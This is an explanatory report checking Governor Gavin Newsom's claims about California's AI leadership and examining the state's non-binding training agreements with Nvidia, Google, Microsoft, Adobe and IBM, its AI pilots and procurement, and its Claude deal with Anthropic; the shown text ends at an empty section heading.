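# Gavin Newsom on California's AI leadership and the state's partnerships with technology companies

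## What does Newsom claim about California and AI, and is it true?

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat and former mayor of San Francisco, has been governor of California since January 2019. He won a second term in 2022 and will leave office in January 2027 because the state limits governors to two terms. Many journalists expect him to run for president in 2028. Columnist Erika D. Smith's *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (May 2026) called a bid probable, and Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (July 2026) described him as preparing for the race.

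Since 2023 Newsom has argued that most of the world's top AI companies are in California, and that the state must therefore both lead the industry and regulate it. His main actions on AI in those years are:

- September 2023: an executive order (a governor's written instruction to state agencies, which needs no vote of the legislature) on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content.
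- May 2024: agreements with five vendors to test generative AI on problems such as highway congestion, the subject of the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024).
- August 2024: an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia on AI training.
- September 2024: the veto of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
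- June 2025: an expert report on frontier models, written at Newsom's request, which the California Governor's Office (2025) announced.
- August 2025: training agreements with Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM.
- September 2025: the signing of SB 53, a law on transparency for the developers of frontier models.
- December 2025: a Technology Innovation Council, which the California Governor's Office (2025) presented as a way to combine innovation with online safety.
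- Spring 2026: an order to raise the standards for AI companies that sell to the state, which Axios covered in Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026).
- May 2026: an order to prepare the state for job losses from AI.
- Mid-2026: a deal with the AI company Anthropic to expand the use of its chatbot, Claude, across state agencies.
- Also in 2026: the signing of SB 813, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety.

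### The argument

Newsom first set out his full reasoning in the recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), the opening clauses that explain the order but don't direct anyone to act. He wrote that California is "home to 35 of the world's top 50" AI companies and that San Francisco and San Jose were dominating the field, "accounting for a quarter of all AI patents, conference papers, and companies globally". He then described the state's aim of staying in the lead, for the benefit of Californians and their economy, and listed dangers including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation. Generative AI, he wrote, "must be deployed and regulated carefully". In the final recital, he called California "uniquely situated to lead the world in responsibly developing, implementing, and governing GenAI" because of its industry, universities, economy and workforce.

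Newsom argues that because the leading AI companies are in California, the state gains more than other places from the growth of AI, and so has a strong interest in keeping those companies and not slowing them down. He also argues that the state has a special duty to regulate AI because so much of the technology comes from California.

Newsom has repeated the argument both when vetoing bills and when signing them. He opened his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) with the count of companies, then cited his "responsibility to regulate this industry". Later in the message, he warned that the bill might hold back innovation that serves the public. He stated the duty most clearly six months afterwards, in the California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). He said that, as home to over half of the top AI companies, "our state carries a unique responsibility"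 for the safe advancement of the industry.

Only Newsom's first claim can be checked by counting. The others are judgments, which people can dispute even if they accept the count. For example, a company's headquarters brings salaries and tax revenue to a state, but businesses that use its products also benefit, wherever they are. Having the companies nearby gives California unusual power over them, and Newsom's conclusion that the state has a duty assumes that such power carries an obligation.

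In *The geography of AI*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Muro and Liu (2021) had already argued that the San Francisco Bay Area's dominance gave it a responsibility to shape the American AI economy for the good. They wanted the region to lead on ethical AI and on the industry's lack of diversity, and to help spread AI activity to other parts of the country. Newsom included something like the first responsibility in his order but left out the second, which would fit poorly with a policy of keeping the companies in California.

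### One number, several descriptions

The count of top AI companies in California has varied between 32, 33 and 35, and the description of them has also changed. The 2023 order counted 35 of the world's "top" 50 AI companies, while the September 2024 veto message counted 32 of the 50 "leading" ones. *California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies* (2025), a March press release from the California Governor's Office, refers to "the nation's top AI companies" in its summary and to the top companies worldwide a few lines later, without distinguishing between the two.

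By September 22, 2025, the California Governor's Office had raised its count from 32 to 33 and added an important qualifier. *California is now home to 3 of the 4 highest valuation companies* (2025) credited the state with 33 of the world's top 50 "privately held" AI companies, and the office used the same words in *Californication of AI?*, a reply to a Republican hearing in Congress. One week later, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) returned to 32 and dropped the qualifier. In October, *Governor Newsom outlines California's economic dominance at the California Economic Summit* (2025) gave the number as 33, without "privately held". The qualifier returned on December 16 and was also in the May 2026 order on jobs, where Newsom counted "33 of the top 50 private AI companies in the world", according to the Miami Herald's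 *California Calls For Workers, Businesses To Prepare For 'Economic Disruption'* (2026), a reprint of a Newsweek story.

When Newsom speaks without a text, he tends to use a different description. In two automatic transcripts, PolitiQuote's *32 of the 50 top market cap AI companies* and PolitiQuote's *I live in a state with 32 of the top 50*, he refers to the top 50 AI companies by "market cap", or market capitalization, the total value of a company's shares. He did so again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as Deep News reported in *Dialogue with California Governor Newsom* (2026). By then, his office had been giving the number as 33 for months. Reporters have also varied the wording. In its coverage of the veto, Fortune (2024) changed Newsom's 50 "leading" companies to the 50 "largest".

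These descriptions refer to different groups of companies. Lists of the most promising startups, the largest AI companies and the AI companies with the most valuable shares would overlap little, and Newsom's number can be right for at most one of them.

### The Forbes list

The number almost certainly comes from the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of 50 privately held AI companies that the business magazine Forbes compiles with two venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Meritech Capital. This is an inference, because Newsom and his staff do not name a source in the text of the order or beside the number in these releases.

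The best evidence is from the summer of 2023. On July 24, six weeks before Newsom signed the order, Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023) broke down that year's Forbes list. Of the 50 companies, 43 were American: 35 in California, four in New York, two in Texas, one in Massachusetts, and one whose staff all worked remotely. The article was mainly about a new Brookings report, which contains the "quarter" of patents, papers and companies that Newsom put in the recital directly after the 35. Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023) paired the same two sources again on August 2. The numbers also agree for 2026. Ferretti (2026), in *Forbes AI 50 2026*, counted 33 startups on the new list with headquarters in California, although this count comes from a trade website, not Forbes. The case is weaker for the 32 of 2024 and 2025 because it rests on the pattern in the other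 years.

Forbes (2026) explains how it makes the list. Companies can apply or be nominated for free, and Forbes and its two partners add others. An algorithm written by Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, then scores the candidates on factors such as funding history, customer growth and employee satisfaction. A panel of judges reviews the top 70 for technical quality and competitiveness, and Forbes editors choose the final 50, which they list alphabetically without ranking them.

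Most of the judges are investors. Of the 16 people on the 2026 panel, 13 disclosed stakes in AI companies, held personally or through their firms, and Sequoia's holdings include both OpenAI and Anthropic. Forbes addresses the most obvious conflict by barring judges from assessing companies in which they have a financial interest. The list is a reasonable guide to which startups investors admire, but it still reflects the perspective of the venture capital industry, much of which is itself in California.

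The list's eligibility rules have changed over the years. An early edition included only American companies, according to Technology Magazine's *Forbes Reveals The AI 50 List*. A later one also admitted Canadian companies, two of which appear in the University of Toronto's *Forbes AI 50 list includes two U of T startups*, which describes a list of North American companies. The 2023 edition was the first to include companies from around the world, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2023), a law firm with six clients on it. Newsom's figure of 35 comes from that edition, so "world's" is a fair description, though it would not have been a year earlier.

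The other condition, that companies be privately held, has not changed. Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024) and Forbes (2025) both present the "most promising" privately held companies, and Forbes' latest call for entries also required companies to be more than 50% independent. A company drops out when it sells shares to the public or a larger firm buys it. If OpenAI listed on the stock exchange, California's count would fall by one even if the company stayed in San Francisco.

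### The companies outside the count

Forbes's rule excludes Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM, the five companies with which Newsom signed his training agreements, because all five are publicly traded (Google through its parent, Alphabet). Anyone asked to name the top AI companies would probably mention at least three of them. The rule excludes them regardless of where they are based, but only Nvidia, Google and Adobe have their headquarters in California. Microsoft is in Washington state and IBM in New York.

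Newsom's number leaves out some of the strongest evidence for his claim and the strongest evidence against it. As of September 2025, only four companies had ever reached a value of $3 trillion. Nvidia, Apple and Alphabet are based in California, while Microsoft is based in Washington state. The Forbes list was not meant to measure California's share of the whole AI industry and can't be used to work it out.

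"Market cap" is the wrong term, because the companies on the Forbes list are private and have no stock market price. The valuations that newspapers report for them come from deals with investors, and Forbes does not order its list by value. A ranking of AI companies by market capitalization would start with the large public companies that Forbes excludes. California might do very well in such a ranking, but the figure of 32 out of 50 does not come from one.

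Newsom's office has helped spread the confusion. The California Governor's Office's *TIME's Person of the Year was Made in California* (December 2025) includes several chatbots' replies to a question about why California is the best place for an AI company. The reply from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, listed Google, Meta and Nvidia among the state's 32 top firms, though all three are ineligible. Earlier on the same page, the staff gave the number as 33.

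A count of companies also gives them all equal weight. San José Spotlight, a local news site, found two San Jose firms, Coactive AI and Vectra AI, on the 2023 list, and each adds as much to California's total as OpenAI does. But by the time of the 2026 list, Ferretti reported, OpenAI had raised $182.6 billion of the 50 companies' combined $305.6 billion, or about 60%.

### Jobs, money and patents

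Newsom's staff often cite the number alongside other statistics, some of which are better evidence. These statistics vary a good deal in how large a lead they show for California.

California's share is lowest for jobs. The state still clearly led in 2024, with 15.7% of US job postings for AI work, against 8.8% in Texas and 5.8% in New York. The governor's staff took these figures from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. But California has nearly 12% of the country's people, so its share of AI postings is only about a third higher than its share of the population. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) put the Bay Area alone at 13% of postings and found AI activity beginning to spread to other regions.

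Investment is far more concentrated. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, Bay Area companies took 51% of the US AI startup funding recorded on Carta, a platform startups use to track who owns their shares. New York state had 11% and Boston 5.5%. These figures cover only Carta's customers. The governor's staff also say that more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2024 went to the Bay Area, which would be a stronger point, but they name no source.

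A longer list of companies gives a lower figure than the Forbes 50. Site Selection, a magazine about where businesses locate, sorted data from the research firm PitchBook and found that 70 of the 500 most highly valued AI firms, or 14%, were in San Francisco. That count excludes Silicon Valley and Los Angeles, so the state's share must be higher.

The "quarter of all AI patents, conference papers, and companies globally" is the statistic with a real error, because it presents a share of the American total as a share of the world total. In a 2021 study, Muro and Liu compared 384 metropolitan areas, all in the United States, and found that San Francisco and San Jose together had about a quarter of the country's AI papers, patents and companies. The data also predate ChatGPT. The patents are from 2010 to 2019, the papers from 2019 and 2020, and the companies from 2019.

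The mistake might have come from *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023), which repeated the finding that July in a sentence that didn't mention the United States, though the sentence before it did. By September the word "globally" was in Newsom's order. The global claim cannot be right on these data, because a quarter of the American total is a quarter of the world's only if no other country has any AI patents, papers or companies. *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, the California Governor's Office release that accompanied the order, also attributed the quarter to California as a whole. That would be too low as the state's share of the national total, since Los Angeles and San Diego were among the next most active areas in the Brookings study. The study provides no support for the global figure, which the governor's staff were still using in October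 2025.

Of the 50 privately held AI companies that Forbes picked as the most promising in 2026, 33 reportedly have their headquarters in California. Newsom's May 2026 order came close to stating this accurately. It specified that the companies were private and overstated the claim only slightly, by calling them "top" companies. His broader point, that no other American state has a comparable AI industry, is sound, and the funding data support it better than the Forbes count does. The count is not relevant to the duty to regulate. California has unusual influence over the most powerful models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all there, and it would have that influence even if the other startups on the list were in Texas.

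## What did the training agreements with Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM commit anyone to?

Newsom's five training agreements are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), signed statements of what the parties intend to do together. None is legally binding, so the companies did not have to train anyone and the state did not have to buy anything. Some of what the companies offered has since reached colleges, but neither the state nor the colleges have published how many people have been trained.

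### The Nvidia agreement

In August 2024, seven weeks before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed the first agreement with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the chancellor's office of the California Community Colleges, the state's two-year public colleges. The governor's office's original press release, *California, NVIDIA launch first of its kind AI collaboration* (2024), lists the aims as training students, educators and workers, supporting job creation, and using AI on problems that affect Californians. Nvidia was to provide the colleges with a curriculum, certifications, hardware, software and AI laboratories. In Government Technology's *California and NVIDIA Partner to Bring AI to Schools, Workplaces*, Newsom's spokesman Alex Stack explained the choice of community colleges: "we need to make sure everybody gets brought along".

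The training was to start with teachers, who would then teach students and other instructors. According to NVIDIA's *Golden Opportunities*, teachers could earn a certificate from Nvidia's Deep Learning Institute, which would give them teaching kits, workshop materials and remote use of computers with Nvidia's chips. Work Shift, a news outlet that covers education and jobs, pointed out that Nvidia already ran this program for individual academics, who needed some expertise in computer science to qualify. The agreement offered a way to expand the program across the state.

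In the original release, Huang said that Nvidia "will train 100,000 students, college faculty, developers, and data scientists". ITPro's *Nvidia promises to give Californians free AI training with new initiative* (2024) repeated the number. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's current version of the release omits the number without noting the change, and Huang's sentence is otherwise the same. Government Technology was already quoting Huang without the number a week after the signing.

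Both versions of the release are also worded more firmly than the agreement. For example, they include the promise that California "will fund" AI training for workers. Work Shift found that the agreement listed many things Nvidia "may" do but required none of them, and Stack told Government Technology that there was no specific timeline.

### The four agreements of 2025

Newsom announced the other agreements on August 7, 2025, at Google's offices in San Francisco. The main reason he gave was jobs. He described "significant declines in hiring" in some coding work and pointed to recent layoffs at Microsoft, Salesforce and Google's parent, Alphabet (Echelman, 2025, *Free AI training comes to California colleges*). Microsoft and Google were both to provide training under the agreements. "The world we invented is now competing against us," Newsom said, according to LAist's *California colleges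 strengthen ties with Big Tech over AI offerings*, "and we've got to step up our game."

His staff also drew on his leadership argument to justify the agreements. In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom partners with world's leading tech companies to prepare Californians* (2025), they cited the top-50 figure as a reason to build such partnerships into education and wrote that the agreements would help keep California "the location of choice for the world's most innovative companies". On this view, the training is partly a way to keep the industry in the state.

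The companies offered different things to different groups:

| Company | Main offer | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (2024) | Certification for instructors, teaching kits, help with AI labs | Community colleges, with some provision for universities and adult education |
| Google | Online courses on AI basics, writing prompts and teaching with AI | Students, teachers, state employees and startups |
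| Microsoft | A bootcamp on AI basics, cybersecurity and Copilot, its AI assistant | Community college faculty |
| Adobe | Design and document software with AI features, lessons in AI literacy, credentials | High schools (grades 9 to 12), colleges and universities |
| IBM | Courses and credentials through its SkillsBuild program, help with curricula and labs | Mainly community colleges |

California State University (CSU) had its own MOU, announced the same day as the agreements with these companies, to which it is not a party. Its chancellor, Mildred García, said in the release that the MOU "memorializes" an industry board on AI and the workforce, which CSU had announced that February.

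### The terms

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Google has almost the same legal terms as the 2025 memorandums of the same title with IBM, Microsoft and Adobe. Each party "retains full discretion" over how it carries out its part, and none has to sign a binding contract later. The parties exchange no money, and each pays its own costs. The agreements last three years, but any party can leave on 30 days' written notice.

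The plans attached to the Google, IBM and Adobe agreements mostly list what each party "may" do. For example, Google may offer its AI Essentials course to community colleges, and IBM may help update their curricula. The list for the chancellor's office is almost the same in all three plans, down to panel discussions on "AI in Industry", so officials probably worked from a template.

The chancellor's office also can't commit the colleges. California's 116 community colleges belong to 73 districts, which are locally governed and legally separate from the state. Under all four MOUs, a company that needs a district to take part must make a separate agreement with it. Angela Musallam, a spokesperson for the state's Government Operations Agency, told Echelman that each school district would also need to approve any deal.

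Google's agreement goes furthest beyond training. Much of it lists products the state might buy later, including licenses for Google Workspace (its email and office software), the Gemini AI tools that work with it, cloud computing and security consulting. The governor signed the agreement, but it did not make a sale for Google. The state would have to pay any fees and follow its usual procurement rules, and each initiative with the governor's office would need a further contract. One stated objective is that both the state and "our private sector partners" achieve "substantial and sustainable benefits".

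In the press release, Newsom's staff wrote that the companies would provide their programs "at no cost to schools and institutions". This is true of some of the offers. Google describes several of its courses as free, and Adobe's list includes free training for high school teachers and free short credentials for college students. But the Adobe memorandum does not commit the company to providing its AI software for free. Access in high schools and universities is "subject to any applicable fees, license terms and conditions". IBM's agreement refers to "cost efficient" access to hardware and software, which may not be free.

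Microsoft's agreement has the most definite plan of the four. The parties "agree to collaborate", with no "may" this time, on a bootcamp for faculty, who would use what they learned to train students. But according to the release, Microsoft and the colleges had already "successfully delivered" a bootcamp on the same three subjects, so the plan was apparently for something they had already done.

The release also promises wider access for "over two million students" in public high schools, community colleges and CSU. That figure is probably just the enrollment of the community colleges, which teach 2.1 million students a year, according to California Community Colleges (2025). The Microsoft memorandum uses "over 2 million" for them alone. CSU would add about 460,000, the systemwide figure in The State Hornet (2025), a student newspaper, and the high schools would add many more. Either way,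 the figure counts students who might get access and doesn't show how many will take a course.

### What has happened since

The clearest result is a further deal between Google and the community colleges, which Campus Technology's *California Community Colleges Google, Partner to Provide Students with AI Skills* (2025) covered that September. Google offered all students and faculty free access to its Gemini chatbot, its NotebookLM research tool, and its career certificates and AI courses. The offer is much more specific than anything in the August MOU. The savings are less clear. In August, Don Daves-Rougeaux, a senior adviser to the colleges' chancellor, told Echelman that the tools would save "hundreds of millions of dollars", but could not give an exact figure. In the colleges' announcement of the Google deal, he put the savings at "millions of dollars".

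Much less has been reported about Nvidia. In the Daily Bruin's *California partners with hardware firm for AI education in community colleges* (2024), Daves-Rougeaux still described the plan in general terms in December 2024, as faculty training and AI literacy for all students. Government Technology reported that Nvidia signed another MOU that month with San José State University and the city of San Jose. A year after Newsom and Huang signed their MOU, Echelman asked for data on the program. Melissa Villarin, a spokesperson for the chancellor's office, said the state would not share any because too few teachers were involved so far. This was a slow start toward Huang's goal of training 100,000 people, though he had not set a deadline and each teacher may reach many students.

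In May 2026, the colleges published a fuller account, *Artificial Intelligence Workplan Accomplishments* (California Community Colleges, 2026). They reported holding training sessions on Gemini, expanding their work with IBM on SkillsBuild, and evaluating AI tools with Adobe. Nvidia and Microsoft appear only in lists of partners. The colleges did not say how many teachers any of the five companies had trained, how many students had finished a course, or whether any AI labs had opened.

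The colleges gave participation numbers for other projects. More than 280 instructors and 8,000 students at 84 colleges tried an AI course assistant from a company called Nectir, and over 450 people took part in training with PlayLab, a tool for building chatbots. The colleges gave no such figures for the five larger companies, though they evidently can count participants.

CSU's industry board has also produced some small-scale results. The university set up the board with the governor's office and ten companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and all five that signed MOUs with Newsom. CSU used a version of the top-50 figure to make its case in the announcement, which its Sonoma State campus published. According to CSU's *CSU AI Workforce Acceleration Board*, the members are to identify the AI skills that employers need, set challenges for students, and provide internships and jobs.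 LAist reported that the university was still working on a portal for the internships in August 2025.

In July 2026 the state announced a short course in AI literacy that came out of the board's work. It was to begin with 500 people around San Diego, some of them community college students and others claiming unemployment benefits, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program* (2026). The state hopes to offer the course to all Californians eventually. The two named technology partners, Amazon Web Services and Instructure, are on the board, but neither is among the five companies that signed training agreements with Newsom.

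All five agreements were still within their three-year terms in late 2026. The Nvidia plan covers the period to August 2027 and the other four run to August 2028, so Newsom's successor will inherit them all. The next governor could leave any of the four that run to 2028 with a month's notice.

### The dispute over companies' access to students

Free training can also promote a company's products. Justin Reich, an associate professor at MIT, told Echelman that the 2025 agreements allowed the companies to recruit new users. Lee Lambert, who runs a community college district in Silicon Valley, made a similar point to Work Shift about the Nvidia deal, though not as a complaint: "Having a trained workforce is to their benefit".

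College officials answer that they wanted their students, about 65% of whom are economically disadvantaged, to have the same kinds of tools as students at places like the University of Michigan. Both sides have a point, because a student can benefit from free software now and the company can profit if the student or the college pays for it later. The four 2025 MOUs do not cover what happens to prices if free access ends.

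The agreements also contain no specific rule on whether companies may use students' data to train their products, a question LAist put to Newsom's office. The later Google deal partly addresses this. The colleges said in their announcement that Gemini would come with data protections and comply with FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of student records.

Another worry is that companies will shape what colleges teach. "Academia is not supposed to create degree programs for specific companies," Kenneth Lutchen, an adviser to the president of Boston University, told Work Shift. Microsoft's bootcamp covers Copilot, and Google may set up a "Gemini Academy" to teach its own tools alongside AI literacy. However, Google's prompting course is "product agnostic", according to the 2025 release, and California has spread its agreements across several vendors. Luke Koslosky, an analyst at Georgetown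 University, saw Nvidia's close involvement as a strength. He considered partnerships weaker when a company hands over a curriculum and does little to follow up.

Stephanie Goldman, president of the Faculty Association of California Community Colleges, told Echelman that the deals sent mixed signals because districts were already spending heavily on software to detect AI in students' work. She also worried that students would rely too heavily on AI and that instructors could lose control over its use in their classrooms. Daves-Rougeaux acknowledged the possible contradiction and said the colleges would keep reviewing their AI tools, including the detection software. Newsom promised in the release to emphasize "critical thinking and analytical skills".

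The state can also reply that the programs are voluntary and that the MOUs call for consulting academic senates, which represent faculty. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Newsom imposed the tools on colleges, but it is less reassuring for an individual instructor, whose district might agree to something without much scrutiny. Echelman noted that some board members in San Diego's school district had not known it had bought AI software that suggested grades.

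CSU's faculty union has been bargaining over AI with the administration, whose opening proposal offered faculty little certainty, as the companies' agreements with the state had. The proposal, California State University's *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), consisted of "general, aspirational principles" that were "not intended to create new rights or obligations".

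The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows whether the training works. "We do not know what AI literacy is," Reich told Echelman, and he expected that to remain true for years. He compared the rush to the one around computer literacy 20 years earlier. Erin Mote, who leads the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, agreed that officials should ask critical questions about the tools, but thought waiting would be the biggest mistake because entry-level jobs were already disappearing. Newsom's case for the deals relies on the same urgency, which is a good reason to try something but doesn't show that these courses help.

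The best evidence from the colleges is about Nectir, a tutoring tool for ordinary courses. In their May 2026 report, average success rates were 3.1% higher in classes that used Nectir's assistant, a statistically significant difference. That is weak evidence of whether a certificate in AI skills helps someone find work.

A few years before the Nvidia deal, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that employers were largely unwilling to hire people who had AI certificates but no four-year degree, Work Shift reported. According to the same article, that might have been starting to change by 2024, with more talk of hiring people for their skills. Tuan Nguyen, who teaches AI at Laney College in Oakland, thought his students were more likely to find work preparing data or testing algorithms at smaller firms than to get jobs at Nvidia or OpenAI.

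## How does California's government buy and use AI?

California's agencies have been acquiring AI tools since 2024, separately from the training agreements, which did not require the state to buy anything. They began with trials that cost a dollar each, and since mid-2026 any state department has been able to buy Anthropic's Claude at half price. Newsom argues that the state can use its buying power to influence how AI companies behave, but so far its procurement rules require much more of the buying agencies than of AI vendors.

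### The 2023 instructions

Newsom's 2023 executive order set agencies a series of tasks over 16 months. The main ones, in the text published by the State of California, were:

- November 2023: Each agency had to appoint a senior manager to list its high-risk uses of generative AI, such as decisions about who can get essential goods and services.
- January 2024: Officials had to issue guidelines for buying and using the tools. These had to cover safety, discrimination, privacy, and notice to people when AI had generated something.
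- March 2024: The Department of Technology had to set up "sandboxes", where agencies could test tools away from live state systems.
- July 2024: Agencies had to consider pilot projects, which had to measure whether AI improved public services and helped employees do their jobs. Officials also had to offer staff training, including on invented text and bias.
- January 2025: Officials had to update the state's procurement rules and contract terms to reflect what they had learned.

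State agencies had to consider AI pilot projects but did not have to run any. The state has since developed more than 20 AI courses for its employees.

The state has had difficulty identifying its high-risk uses of AI. Five weeks after issuing the order, Newsom signed AB 302, a separate law that requires a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, whether or not they use generative AI. The state reported none in the first inventory, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), a CalMatters story. That was hard to believe, because the prison system had been scoring inmates with software called COMPAS for at least a decade.

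The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. Three assess prisoners or people on parole, two check students' exams or writing, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims. The department questioned agencies more closely this time, but each agency still decides whether a system counts. Six agencies, including the transportation department (Caltrans), reported a high-risk system and then withdrew it.

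### The pilots

In May 2024 the state paid five companies $1 each for six-month trials of generative AI tools. Nick Maduros, then head of the state tax department, said in a story carried by Newsday that if the tools did not serve the public better, "then we're out a dollar". The companies had to disclose which language models they used, according to PBS's *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access*.

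Three projects led to contracts, which Newsom announced in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025). The trials also included a tool to help people who are not fluent in English find out about public benefits, but it was not one of the three.

| Project | Contractor | Underlying model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic analysis (Caltrans) | Accenture | OpenAI models, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | About $3.5 million together with road safety |
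| Road safety (Caltrans) | Deloitte | Google's Gemini | Included above |
| Tax call center | SymSoft Solutions | Anthropic's Claude | Up to $444,600 for one year |

The call center figure is from Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025). The Caltrans figure is the remainder of the $3.9 million total in *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, a Sacramento Bee story in Government Technology.

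The call center tool transcribes a taxpayer's call, removes personal information, searches the department's reference material and drafts an answer, which an employee checks before using. An early analysis found that the tool saved 1.5% of the time employees spent on calls. The department estimated that this would let the center answer over 10,000 more calls a year, on top of roughly 800,000. If so, the contract costs up to $44 per extra call.

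That saving is too small for the department to stop moving 280 people from other work to help with calls during peak tax periods, which was its original aim for the tool. Calls rise by more than 50% in those months. The result is also early, from when only about a quarter of the center's employees had started using the tool.

Most of the evidence on the Caltrans tools is in the California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), the state's entry for a national award, which was bound to present them favorably. The traffic tool, in service since August 2025, combines seven data systems and lets engineers ask questions in plain English. It has cut the time needed to analyze a stretch of highway from hours to minutes, and it detects delays at individual monitoring stations with 95% accuracy. The department gives no figures on whether traffic now moves faster.

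The road safety tool followed in November 2025. It uses more than 30 datasets to find places that are dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists, then drafts a digest for the engineers who investigate them. In the first two weeks, nearly 60 engineers used it to produce 560 drafts. Each would have taken 20 to 30 hours by hand, so the department estimated that the tool saved 11,200 to 16,800 hours of work.

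This estimate is misleading. Sixty engineers on 40-hour weeks work only 4,800 hours in two weeks, so they could not have compiled anything close to 560 digests by hand. Without the tool, most of the "avoided" work would not have been done. The estimate also leaves out the engineers' time checking the drafts. The tool may still be valuable because it lets them examine many more locations, but it should be judged by whether fewer people die or are seriously injured on the roads.

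Newsom compared the projects with the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). "We're DOGE, but better", he said, because California was working "with people, not to people", according to KQED's *A Kinder, Gentler DOGE*. Anica Walls, president of the union that represents the call center's employees, told the Bee that the state had consulted workers too late, five months after the union had endorsed the projects in Newsom's press release. A state spokesman replied that officials had met with unions more than a dozen times about the executive order.

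### Poppy and Claude

Poppy is an AI assistant that the California Department of Technology built for state employees. They use it for tasks such as drafting letters, summarizing documents and checking paperwork against policy. It gives them access to models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the state can change suppliers without replacing the system. About 2,700 people in 70 departments tried it in a pilot that began in September 2025, and it became available statewide on July 1, 2026. The department's announcement, *Poppy* (2026), says that users saved time but does not say how much. It also says that departments' data would not be used to train AI models.

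Departments can pay $8 per user per month for Poppy or buy a shared allowance for $7,500 to $50,000 a month. In *Rate Adjustments* (2026), the California Department of Technology expected Poppy to cost $3.0 million and bring in $1.9 million in its first full year, then to cover its costs the year after. The department also wrote that Poppy did not need a "Budget Change Proposal", the form departments use to request new spending, but it had filed one, titled *Poppy*, for $1 million in the same year.

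Two days before Poppy's statewide release, Newsom announced the agreement with Anthropic. State departments, cities and counties can buy Claude at 50% off the price per user, with free training and technical help from Anthropic. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) gives these terms, but not the price in dollars or the number of users the state expects to pay for.

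Some agencies were already using Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits, and the Department of Health Care Services uses it for internal work on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The technology and emergency services departments use it to find and fix security flaws in state software. The California Governor's Office's *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) listed the same uses again in August, still without any measured results, though it included results for other projects, such as 900 hours saved by a simpler sales tax form.

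The federal government had received a much cheaper offer. In August 2025 the GSA, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced that each agency could have Claude for $1 for up to a year. California gets Claude at half price, but its cost rises with every user. The federal offer was temporary, though, and Anthropic could hope that agencies would pay far more once their employees relied on Claude. California's own $1 trials had worked in a similar way.

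### The dispute with the Pentagon

Before California signed its agreement, the Trump administration had tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred it from some military contracts and subcontracts, according to Newsday.

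In late March, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. Lin found that the designation was meant to punish Anthropic rather than protect national security, as The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) reported. The administration appealed on April 2.

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on March 30, 2026, during the dispute. It directs the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state must issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from that company. The Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* called this the order's most consequential clause.

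The clause had little practical effect on the Anthropic agreement. It covers only new designations, and the judge had already blocked this one. California's chief information officer, Chris Given, told Politico that the issue "just didn't come up" in the negotiations, The Next Web reported. The clause matters more for future disputes, because it gives California a process for making its own decision.

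### Who advises the state

In December 2025 Newsom created a council of 33 technology advisers, all named by the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts*. They work in four groups, on children's online safety, fraud, government services, and the economy and workforce. Most come from universities, nonprofits and research institutes. The members include Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation, Daniel Ho of Stanford, Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley, Molly Kinder of Brookings and former US senator Laphonza Butler. The California Chamber of Commerce has a representative, but no member is listed as working for an AI developer.

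Companies advise the state in other ways. A separate body, the California Breakthrough Group, brings in business executives to help make government more efficient, and Newsom's staff say its work saved $12 million through pooled technology contracts. Under the June agreement, Anthropic's developers advise agencies on how to fit Claude into their work. This advice is useful, but Anthropic earns more if the agencies buy more seats.

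### The conflict-of-interest objection

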